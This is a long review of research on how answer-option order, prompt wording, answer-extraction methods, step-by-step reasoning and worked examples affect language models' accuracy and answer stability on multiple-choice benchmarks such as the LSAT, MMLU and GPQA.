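Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models five-option questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test of logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Two of the models are small and distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they learned to imitate its written reasoning.

The models answered 1,037 questions from ten older tests in the original order and again in a shuffled order that was the same for every model. The table shows their accuracy and how many questions they got right in only one of the two orders.

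| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
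| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |

No model's accuracy changed significantly. Because a significance test can miss a real difference, Ku also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out a change of 2 points or more in either direction. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three of their tests, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B passed two, Kimi K2 Thinking passed one, and the distilled models passed none. R1 Distill 7B's accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, but its answers to 308 questions switched between right and wrong, so the margin of error is about 3 points.

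Ku also counted how often each model chose each letter and found no significant difference from an even split. Since the distilled models lost about as many correct answers as they gained, Ku concludes that they respond randomly rather than by position.

The equal gains and losses don't support that conclusion by themselves. A model that always answers A would get a fifth of the questions right in any random order, so after a shuffle about 16% would go from right to wrong and another 16% from wrong to right. The gains and losses would be equal even though position caused all of them. The letter counts rule out a strong general preference of this kind, but they would not reveal a model that chooses early options more often on some questions and late ones more often on others.

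The large models' high accuracy left little room for answer order to matter. GPT-5 got about a dozen questions wrong in each ordering, so no more than about 25 could have changed between right and wrong. The older tests may also have been in the models' training data, and a model that had memorized an answer's content would pick it in any position. Ku repeated the experiment on 77 questions from an April 2025 test that none of the models could have seen, and again found no significant change. But that sample is too small to show much. R1 Distill Llama 8B gained almost 12 points on it after the shuffle, while its accuracy on the larger set stayed the same.

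It is also unclear how much reasoning contributed to this stability. In a separate experiment, Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but compared only their accuracy, which stayed above 95% on the larger set. A shuffle with thinking switched off would have shown whether the models needed thinking to give stable answers.

### Changes that occur without reordering

A raw flip rate overstates the effect of order when a model also changes its answers to identical prompts. In the repeat test by Ok and colleagues, gpt-6-luna was the only one of three OpenAI models that changed significantly more answers when the order changed than when the prompt stayed the same.

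The flip rate for these models covers four calls, which give random variation more chances to appear. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that a model wavers between two answers to a question, choosing the rarer one with probability p on each call, and let x = p(1 − p). Then

chance that two calls disagree = 2x

chance that four calls do not all agree = 4x − 2x²

Four identical calls should produce 2 − x times as many changed answers as two. Since x lies between 0 and 0.25, that is between 1.75 and 2 times as many.

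| Model | Changed answers, same prompt twice | Expected over four identical calls | Flip rate, four orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 3.0% to 3.4% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 10.9% to 12.4% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 29.4% to 33.6% | 34.2% |

Random variation alone could therefore produce nearly all of the flips in all three models, so most of gpt-6-luna's 34.2% flip rate is not evidence of order sensitivity. These expected values are rough because they assume independent calls and only two competing answers, and because the repeat disagreement was measured on only 535 questions.

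When the models' answers changed, they also showed little tendency to favor any letter. Their positional skew was between 0.011 and 0.026. A model that always picked the letter A on the four-option questions where its answer changed would score 0.433. Ok and colleagues found no statistically significant skew in any of the three.

The models were asked for one-letter replies, so the test doesn't show how written reasoning would affect the results. It is also hard to tell from a short reply how much hidden reasoning came before it. The figures show how stable the models' final answers are, but not whether reasoning made them stable.

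Ku's data allow a similar check on the distilled models, because every model also answered each question five times in the original order. R1 Distill 7B gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of the 1,037 questions, and R1 Distill Llama 8B did so on 44.6%. When five answers are not all the same, at least four of the ten pairs differ. Two runs of the same prompt therefore disagree, on average, on at least 26% of questions for the 7B model and 22% for the 8B model.

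Those rates are close to the 29.7% and 25.0% of questions whose answers changed after the shuffle. The comparison isn't exact, since the shuffle counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. But the similarity is better support than the equal gains and losses for Ku's view that much of the distilled models' instability is random.

### Harder questions and newer models

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test of current models in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They used 1,200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark and 500 law exam questions from LEXam, with between 4 and 32 options each. Six language models answered every question with the options in eight different orders, which were the original, its reversal and six random ones. The models also answered each question eight times in the original order, to measure how much their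 answers varied when the order stayed the same. The models were GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, all set to low reasoning effort.

Even with the order fixed, the models often changed their answers. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer all eight times on 82.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 83.0% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 42.1%. Reordering raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share was 46.3% with the order fixed and 51.1% with reordering.

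GPT-6.1-sol changed far more answers here than in the MMLU test. The questions were harder and the model had eight chances to change an answer instead of two or four, so the noise floor from one benchmark can't be used for another.

When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions. Its answers changed on a tenth of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about a third of a percentage point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A count like Ku's, which includes only changes between right and wrong, would also leave out the 52 switches between wrong options, nearly a third of all the changes.

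To compare the models on equal terms, Song and colleagues selected 487 questions that every model answered correctly at first. Across all eight orders, GPT-6.1-sol stayed correct on 98.4% of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 97.7%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 96.1%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 92.6%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 84.8% and GLM-5.3-Flash on 69.6%. These losses include random changes, which account for most of the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash. Of the questions it first got right, it later failed at least once on 42.1% when they were repeated unchanged, and reordering added 5.9 percentage points.

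The study mainly examined a different kind of model. Song and colleagues tested two versions of TypeSafe's Jev, which assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives. They also tested twelve models that other developers built to behave like Jev. These twelve choose the most probable option without generating any text.

These twelve models answered repeated requests far more consistently than the language models did, giving the same answer to all eight identical requests on 91.9% to 100% of the questions. Yet reordering raised their share of changed answers by 36 to 69 percentage points. One of them never changed an answer when the request was simply repeated, but lost 23.2% of its initially correct answers when the order varied.

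Hanna and Feng found a similar pattern when they prompted ordinary models to reason. Direct answers were repeatable but sensitive to order. With reasoning, answers depended less on order but varied more at random. Song and colleagues did not match the models in training or size, so reasoning may not explain the difference between the two groups. Running the same models with reasoning switched off would be a fairer comparison.

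Song and colleagues' results also look milder than those of Paruchuri and colleagues, who attributed half to three quarters of the flip rate of two Gemini models to option order. The two studies used different models and questions, and they may also have treated labels differently. In Song and colleagues' test, each option keeps its label when it moves. A model that prefers a certain label would therefore favour the same content in every order, so its preference could not cause a flip. The test measures only the effect of position, not a bias towards particular labels.

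### Prompt wording

Ku also tested whether the instructions matter. One prompt asked for the answer. Another told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and eliminate the wrong options one by one. A third asked for only the letter.

On the 1,037 questions, the prompt made no significant difference to any model's overall accuracy. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three prompts, and every equivalence test ruled out a difference of 2 points. Claude Opus 4 also passed every test. The distilled models again passed none, because their answers varied too much for such a narrow margin. The only significant difference was on logical reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the instructor prompt.

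On the larger set, R1 Distill Llama 8B scored about the same with all three prompts (63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%). The smaller set of 77 questions was misleading here as well. The model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% on it, a significant difference that looks like strong sensitivity to wording.

These prompts give the model different instructions. They don't test the small changes in capitals, separators and spacing that had large effects on older models, although a model unaffected by different instructions seems unlikely to be affected by such small changes. Ku compared only total accuracy, so the figures also don't show how many individual answers changed with the prompt.

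### Whether longer reasoning changes the bias

If reasoning weakens the effect of order, more reasoning might weaken it further. It could also strengthen the effect, by letting the model generate more support for an answer it favored early on. We can't tell which by comparing short and long responses, because models tend to write more about hard questions, and answers to hard questions are less stable anyway.

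For example, suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each easy question and 3,000 on each hard one, and that changing the format flips its answer on 5% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. Its answers flip eight times as often on the questions where it writes more, but the extra tokens may have had no effect on the hard questions, or may even have prevented some flips. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same question, either by changing the effort setting or by cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer. A model that is cut short, however, may not have reached a conclusion and may fall back on its first guess.

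Models seem to write longer responses when their first guess is further from the conclusion they reach after reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 557 tokens on a Chinese character-counting task when the two were close and 736 when they were further apart, an increase of 32%. The increase was 21% for QwQ-32B and 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A misleading first guess may therefore both lengthen the response and bias the answer, without the length causing the bias.

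The same problem can make long reasoning look beneficial. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models bias numerical estimates according to their own values. Longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models, and on eight of nine questions for Claude Opus 4.7. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on their disfavoured side of a threshold. The paper therefore warns against reading the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias, and treats changing the effort setting as the better test.

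*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) sets the amount of reasoning experimentally to test cognitive biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Across four model families and 30 test items, the reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their bias was 0.031 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074.

None of these three papers measures the effect of option order, so they mainly show how easily a correlation with length can mislead. Li and colleagues tested the effect of position in a task where the model answers from several documents. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed more evenly across document positions than non-reasoning models. Li and colleagues recommend spending more tokens on reasoning as a general remedy, but their comparison doesn't fully support this because the models also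 differ in other ways. Ku and Song and colleagues did not vary the amount of reasoning in their shuffling tests either.

### Reasoning from the options

A model can pass a shuffling test and still depend heavily on the list of options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured how much models gain from seeing the options while they reason. It tested 25 open models, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on questions from 15 benchmarks. In one condition the model saw the options before reasoning, and in another it had to answer without them.

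All models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher with the options, and the gain was larger still for reasoning models. Some of it comes from lucky guesses. To allow for these on four-option questions, Raman and colleagues assumed that a model would guess whenever it failed to find the answer on its own:

adjusted score = 0.75 × score without options + 0.25

A model that gets 60% of questions right without options has an adjusted score of 70%. Reasoning models generally scored higher than their adjusted scores when they could see the options.

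Reasoning models could also have worked out an approximate answer and picked the nearest option, but this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a model was right with the options and wrong without them. In the rest, the model may have eliminated implausible options or worked backwards from the options, for instance by substituting each one into an equation.

Raman and colleagues call this exploitation, though it isn't always a flaw. Options can clarify what a question asks for, and checking candidate answers is a sensible way to solve an equation. The size of the gain also depends on how strictly the software marks answers written without options. It counted a numerical answer as wrong if any digit the model gave was inaccurate.

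A two-step version of the test gave less clear results. The models first reasoned without options, then saw them and chose one. To allow for mistakes in matching, Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either step gave the right answer. Reasoning models scored higher this way than when they saw the options from the start, but they also reasoned twice. When Raman and colleagues switched off the second round of reasoning in the Qwen3 models, seeing the options from the start gave higher scores again. Three large models without reasoning training showed the same pattern.

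To make elimination less useful, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". With n options per question, the phrase replaced the correct answer in 1/n of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest. A model that always chose the phrase would therefore score no better than chance.

In the two-step test, this lowered most models' accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When the correct answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 chose the new option only 58% of the time and often chose a wrong answer instead. It chose the new option on just 6% of the questions where another option was correct, so a general preference for that option alone doesn't explain the 58%.

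Llama-3-70B, which has no such reasoning training, did worse, recognising a missing answer 46% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two models may not have had the same chance to reason after seeing the options. Raman and colleagues also caution that some questions may have no single clearly correct answer, which would make the phrase hard to judge.

Replacing an option changes the content of a question, so these losses are not format effects like those in the shuffling tests. But they show that a reasoning model doesn't necessarily work out its answer before looking for it in the list. The options enter into its reasoning, so their order can influence the conclusion even when the model has no preference for any letter.

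## Does free-text reasoning make scores depend on answer extraction?

Free-text reasoning does make scores depend on answer extraction. When a model reasons before it answers, software has to find the chosen option in several sentences, and different extraction methods can find different options in the same reply. The choice of method can shift a score by several percentage points and change whether reasoning appears to help. Worked examples make replies much easier for software to read. Asking for a fixed final line after the reasoning is less reliable, because small models don't always produce it.

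### The two readouts

Picking the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D right after "Answer:" always gives a letter, even if the model would have written something else.

Scoring a model by its letter probabilities works only if they are read where the model is due to write a letter. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers and 75.8% when scored by letter probabilities in a plain prompt with five examples. It scored 21.1%, worse than guessing, when the prompt used the model's chat format and the letter probabilities were compared at the start of the reply. A similar comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no standard correction would fix the scores.

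A reasoned reply begins with words such as "Plants use light", so its first token can't reveal the choice, and a search rule or a second model has to extract it from the full text. Suppose a model replies to the earlier photosynthesis question, where carbon dioxide is option B, as follows:

```
Plants give off oxygen, so A is wrong. They take in carbon dioxide,
so the answer is B. Their nitrogen comes from the soil, which rules out C.
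```

A rule that looks for a letter after "the answer is" returns B, which is correct, but a rule that takes the last standalone capital letter returns C, so the reply counts as wrong.

The same problem occurs with real replies. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to replies from five open reasoning models. In one reply, Qwen3-32B gave its final answer as the text of an option, and the last-letter rule extracted a "C" that was a unit of measurement. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B ranked first under the strictest rule and Qwen3-14B under the last-letter rule. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored between 15.3% and 72.1% depending on the rule.

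### First-token choices and written answers

Even without any reasoning, a model's most probable letter at the first token often differs from the answer in its written text. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for four open models asked to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. A specially trained 7-billion-parameter model extracted the written answers, with over 99% accuracy on test replies. The last two columns give the entropy of the answers when the options were shuffled, where 0 means the answer never changed.

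| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were clearly more stable than the first-token choices for the three models where the two often disagreed, and equally stable for Mistral-7B. The pattern was the same with typos, swapped letters and swapped words. When Wang and colleagues added three options such as "I do not know", the first-token choice changed on up to nearly 70% of the questions. The written answer changed much less often, except for Mistral-7B, where both changed on about a quarter of the questions.

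They also conclude that option order matters more than the other changes they tried. That comparison is uneven because they took a majority vote over five option orders when testing typos and swapped words, but not when testing order itself. The vote alone would make answers look more stable in the typo and word-swap tests.

Llama-2-7B's entropy fell by a third when only the method of reading its answers changed. Researchers who switched to written answers only when the model reasoned would mistakenly attribute that improvement to the reasoning.

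Written answers can also be misleadingly stable. Llama-2-7B refused to answer any of the 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. Its accuracy was zero whichever letter was correct, so its RStd, which measures how much accuracy varies between letters, was also zero, the best possible value.

### Search rules, a second model and human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared three automatic extraction methods with human annotators. They tested eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, using four prompts. Annotators read 1,000 of the replies, 250 per prompt, and recorded the option chosen in each. The three methods were letter probabilities, a list of 18 search rules tried in order, and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives each method's agreement with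 the annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Prompt | Letter probabilities | Search rules | xFinder (8B) | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | not possible | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| "Answer: [label]" only | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

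Both automatic methods agreed least with people on replies that included reasoning, although people had little trouble reading them. This disagreement affects the eight models' average accuracy.

| Prompt | Accuracy by search rules | Accuracy by xFinder | Replies where no rule matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
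| "Answer: [label]" only | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Five worked examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

Reasoning did not improve scores over a bare answer line when search rules extracted the answers, but it improved them by 2.3 points when xFinder extracted answers from the same replies. For Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning lowered the measured score from 44.2% to 38.8% with the search rules but raised it slightly, from 44.3% to 44.9%, with xFinder.

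### Replies that contradict themselves

The annotators found no valid answer to extract in 29 of the 250 reasoned replies, compared with 5 of the 250 replies with only an answer line. Of the 29, eleven contained conflicting answers, ten hit the 512-token limit, seven were irrelevant or named no available option, and one was a refusal.

In one conflicting reply, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but finished with "Answer: B. Africa". A search rule returns B, while a reader who follows the argument would expect A. Molfese and colleagues told their annotators to mark such replies as invalid. Scoring the final line could also be justified, since a user would act on it, but a study has to apply one policy throughout.

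xFinder rarely notices these conflicts. When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the final answer contradicted the reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. It sometimes answers the question itself as well. Given text that listed the options and stated that one was correct, without naming it, xFinder still returned a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters were right. Some of its higher scores could therefore reflect its own knowledge.

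Jo and colleagues instead give the model its own reasoning, add "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. This raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best search rule for each model. When the two methods gave different answers, this one agreed with human readers far more often. But the model that completes the answer may add its own knowledge here too. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.8% when it completed its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B completed them.

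### Missing answers that look like format effects

Most studies count a reply as wrong if they can't extract an answer. In that case,

score = share of replies with a readable answer × accuracy among those replies

If a model is right in 80% of its readable replies, its score is 79.2% when 99% of replies are readable and 72.0% when 90% are. A template change that affects only readability would then look like a 7-point change in the model's ability. Hanna and Feng encountered this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose apparent gain from reasoning on MMLU came from unreadable direct answers.

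Leaving out unreadable replies can also bias the result. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, a 2026 paper on checking claims that contain numbers, a strict extraction rule rejected 58.3% of one system's replies and a looser one rejected 1.9%. The looser rule raised overall accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%. But accuracy on one group of true claims fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because the strict rule had discarded wrong answers.

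Extraction failures affect flip rates more than accuracy, because one unreadable reply can make a question look unstable. If an extraction rule misses 8.2% of replies, as in the reasoning condition above, and the misses are independent, then 1 − 0.918⁴, or 29%, of questions have at least one unreadable reply across four orderings. The real share would be lower, because misses tend to fall on the same long or difficult questions.

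Token limits are a common cause of missing answers. Verma varied the limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Accuracy was 0.08% with 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. In another experiment, Verma compared free text with JSON, a structured data format. Free text at first scored only 27.2% because the model's thinking mode was on and its reasoning ran past the limit. With thinking off, free text scored 90.9%. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 3% to 7% of the replies that Jo and colleagues collected contained unfinished reasoning, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself.

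A cut-off reply can also make a model look biased toward certain answer letters if the software takes the first letter it finds, as may have happened with MedGemma. Reordering the options would then change the recorded answer even though the model never gave one.

Small habits of style can do the same. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint changed models' answers. Every reply was correct, but measured accuracy was 38.5% without the hint and zero with it. The software treated a citation marker at the end of a reply as part of the answer, and models added the marker more often when the prompt contained the hint.

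### What a fixed format gains and costs

Worked examples reduce these errors by showing where the answer goes. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had models reason step by step to join the last letters of four names. The table shows accuracy when software searched the models' text for the answer and when a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracted it.

| Model | Search, no examples | Search, one | Search, four | Second model, no examples | Second model, one | Second model, four |
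|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.6% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 60.7% | 58.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 60.1% | 75.5% | 57.5% | 67.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.4% | 17.4% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 39.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.9% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 88.7% |

With four examples, the two methods differed by less than two points for every model. The search alone would show that four examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 21 points, but according to the second model's reading, they lowered it by 4. This task is not multiple-choice, but the same error could occur in one that is.

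In the MMLU-Redux test, five worked examples cut the share of unmatched replies to 0.8% and gave the highest average accuracy under either extraction method. The examples showed answers without reasoning, but on science and mathematics questions the models scored higher when they reasoned (47.2% against 45.4% by xFinder).

Asking only for "Answer: [label]" made it possible to extract an answer from nearly every reply, but it lowered scores on the science and mathematics questions by 3.6 points compared with reasoning. The drop probably comes from losing the reasoning rather than from the line itself, because the reasoning prompt asked for the same line at the end. Even with that line requested, no answer could be extracted from 8.2% of the reasoning replies. No condition had reasoning without the fixed line, so we can't tell how the line affects scores when it comes last.

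More elaborate formats can reduce accuracy even when software reads every answer correctly. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to put their whole reply, including the reasoning, into JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. If their software couldn't parse a reply, it used a search rule instead. The six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average. The losses were frequent on multiple-choice logic puzzles and mostly not significant on graduate-level science questions. Adding examples of the format to the prompt left most of the loss, but letting the model reason freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of it. Three newer closed models lost nothing on average.

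Software can also force a format by blocking every token that would break it. Studies disagree on whether this lowers scores. Verma found that forcing JSON, rather than just asking for it, lowered GSM8K scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to asking for the format, and Nguyen and colleagues found that forcing it raised accuracy. Part of the disagreement comes from answer extraction. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K, but the parser could read only 0.2% of its unforced replies and rejected even correct JSON wrapped in a code block.

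### From choosing an option to reading the answer

When a model reasons in free text, part of its sensitivity to format shifts from how it chooses an answer to how that answer is extracted. In the letter-joining task without examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.9 points across prompt wordings when software searched the text for the answer, and 4.3 points when a second model extracted it. Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from how easily the software could find the answer. Jo and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that changing the option labels hardly affected their reasoning models' scores, but changing the extraction rule changed the models' ranking.

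Sensitivity that comes from answer extraction is easier to fix than a bias in the model, because experimenters can raise the token limit, read a sample of the failures and score the same replies again. But extraction doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. Hanna and Feng extracted answers from written text with and without reasoning, and option order still affected which content the models chose. Annotators also found only two replies in 1,000 that attached the wrong letter to an option's text. Better extraction would remove false answer changes and missing answers, but it wouldn't stop a model from arguing for a different option when the options are reordered.

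## How do the two methods change accuracy, and does that explain the gains in stability?

Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy mainly on questions that involve mathematics or logic. Worked examples usually add less, and they can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. More accurate models flip their answers less often when the format changes, partly because correct answers to the same question always match. But accuracy doesn't fully explain how reasoning affects stability. In some tests, accuracy rose while the flip rate stayed the same, and in others the flip rate changed while accuracy stayed nearly the same.

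### What reasoning adds

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers of three conferences and found 110 that compared reasoning prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 12.3 points on mathematics, 6.9 on logic and 14.2 on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

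Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, with similar results. Reasoning raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on the word problems of GSM8K, but by little or nothing on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Outside mathematics and logic, the gain was significant in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset, and 26 of those were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Both benchmarks include mathematical subjects, so the team separated out the items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. These accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU.

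In another test, the models first wrote a formal plan, such as a Python program, then solved it directly, solved it step by step or passed it to other software. Having the plan often accounted for less of the gain than working through the steps, and the software was usually more accurate than step-by-step solving. A model that calculates its answer has less need to weigh the options, so reasoning may also stabilise answers most on questions that require calculation. Splitting flip rates by whether an equals sign is present would test this.

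Average accuracy can hide a loss of reliability. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 25 times with each prompt. For the five models with no special training to reason, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 4.4 points (GPT-4o mini, not significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash), compared with an instruction to answer without thinking.

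The share of questions that a model got right in all 25 runs rose by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models, including a drop of 17.2 points (34 questions) for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A slight loss of reliability on easy questions is enough to cause such a fall. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the runs are independent, it is right in all 25 runs with probability p²⁵. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that without reasoning the model is always right on the easy ones and right 30% of the time on the hard ones. If reasoning changes these figures to 98% and 80%, average accuracy rises from 65% to 89%. But 0.98²⁵ is only about 0.60, so the expected share of questions it gets right in all 25 runs falls from 50% to about 30%. The 25 runs measure repeatability, not the effect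 of option order, but they fit Hanna and Feng's finding that answers vary more between identical prompts when the model reasons first.

The three reasoning models gained little from the instruction. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini answered correctly every time also fell, by 13.1 points. Replies took 20% to 80% longer.

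These gains depend on the baseline. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about how to answer, many models reasoned briefly anyway. Some of the measured benefit of "Think step by step" may therefore arise because the baseline prompt lowers accuracy by telling the model not to reason.

### What worked examples add

On multiple-choice tests, the gain from worked examples ranges from almost nothing to several points. Five examples added about 3 points on MMLU for the 20 older models that Zheng and colleagues tested, and hardly changed GPT-4o's score in the study by Guan and colleagues. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) reports a larger gain on a test of abstract language. Gemma-2-9B scored 73.6% with two examples, and no model scored above 65.8% without them, so the examples added more than 7 points.

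Examples help most when they supply information about the task that the model lacks. In the news-sorting test of *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, one example raised Llama 3.1 8B from near-total failure to competitive accuracy. Gemini and GPT-4o mini gained little, and Llama 4 Scout got worse as the number of examples grew. Newer models can still benefit if the task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested closed models on graphs whose layout had to be inferred from the prompt. GPT-6.1-Terra gained substantially from examples and exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. An ordinary multiple-choice question needs much less explanation than this graph task.

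Examples can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 sentences labelled positive or negative as examples. They then edited some of the sentences, for instance from "I can say" to "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and changed the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below accuracy without any examples. Their explanation is that models also infer from the examples what kind of input will follow.

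Examples with reasoning can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems similar to the test question. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by 1% to 5% with one example and by 4% to 8% with three. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked similar, or failed to apply a method that would have worked. Removing the examples before the model gave its final answer recovered part of the loss.

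### How accuracy limits flips

Suppose a model answers N questions with K options each, in all K rotations, and A is its average accuracy over the NK answers. It then gives NK(1 − A) wrong answers. A question that flips receives at least two different answers, and only one of them can be right, so every flipping question accounts for at least one wrong answer. With flip rate F, there are NF flipping questions, and therefore

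NF ≤ NK(1 − A)

F ≤ K(1 − A)

For four options, the limits are as follows.

| Accuracy | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|
| 75% or less | 100% |
| 85% | 60% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 4% |

A method that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% thus halves the highest possible flip rate, even if it does nothing else for stability.

The actual flip rate can be far below the limit, because it depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. A model with 80% accuracy on 100 four-option questions gives 80 wrong answers out of 400. Those 80 could be distributed in any of the following ways.

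| Where the 80 wrong answers fall | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 20 questions, each with the same wrong answer in all four rotations | 0% |
| 20 questions, each with different wrong answers across the four rotations | 20% |
| 40 questions, each wrong in two rotations | 40% |
| 80 questions, each wrong in one rotation | 80% |

If W is the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation, and w is the average number of wrong answers per flipping question, then

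F = K × (1 − A − W) ÷ w

Higher accuracy lowers the flip rate if W and w stay the same. But if a method corrects only answers that were consistently wrong, A rises by as much as W falls, and the flip rate doesn't change.

### Accuracy and flips across models

In practice, more accurate models flip less. Ok and colleagues compared the flip rate and accuracy of their 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, reading the answers from letter probabilities, and found a rank correlation of −0.95 between the two.

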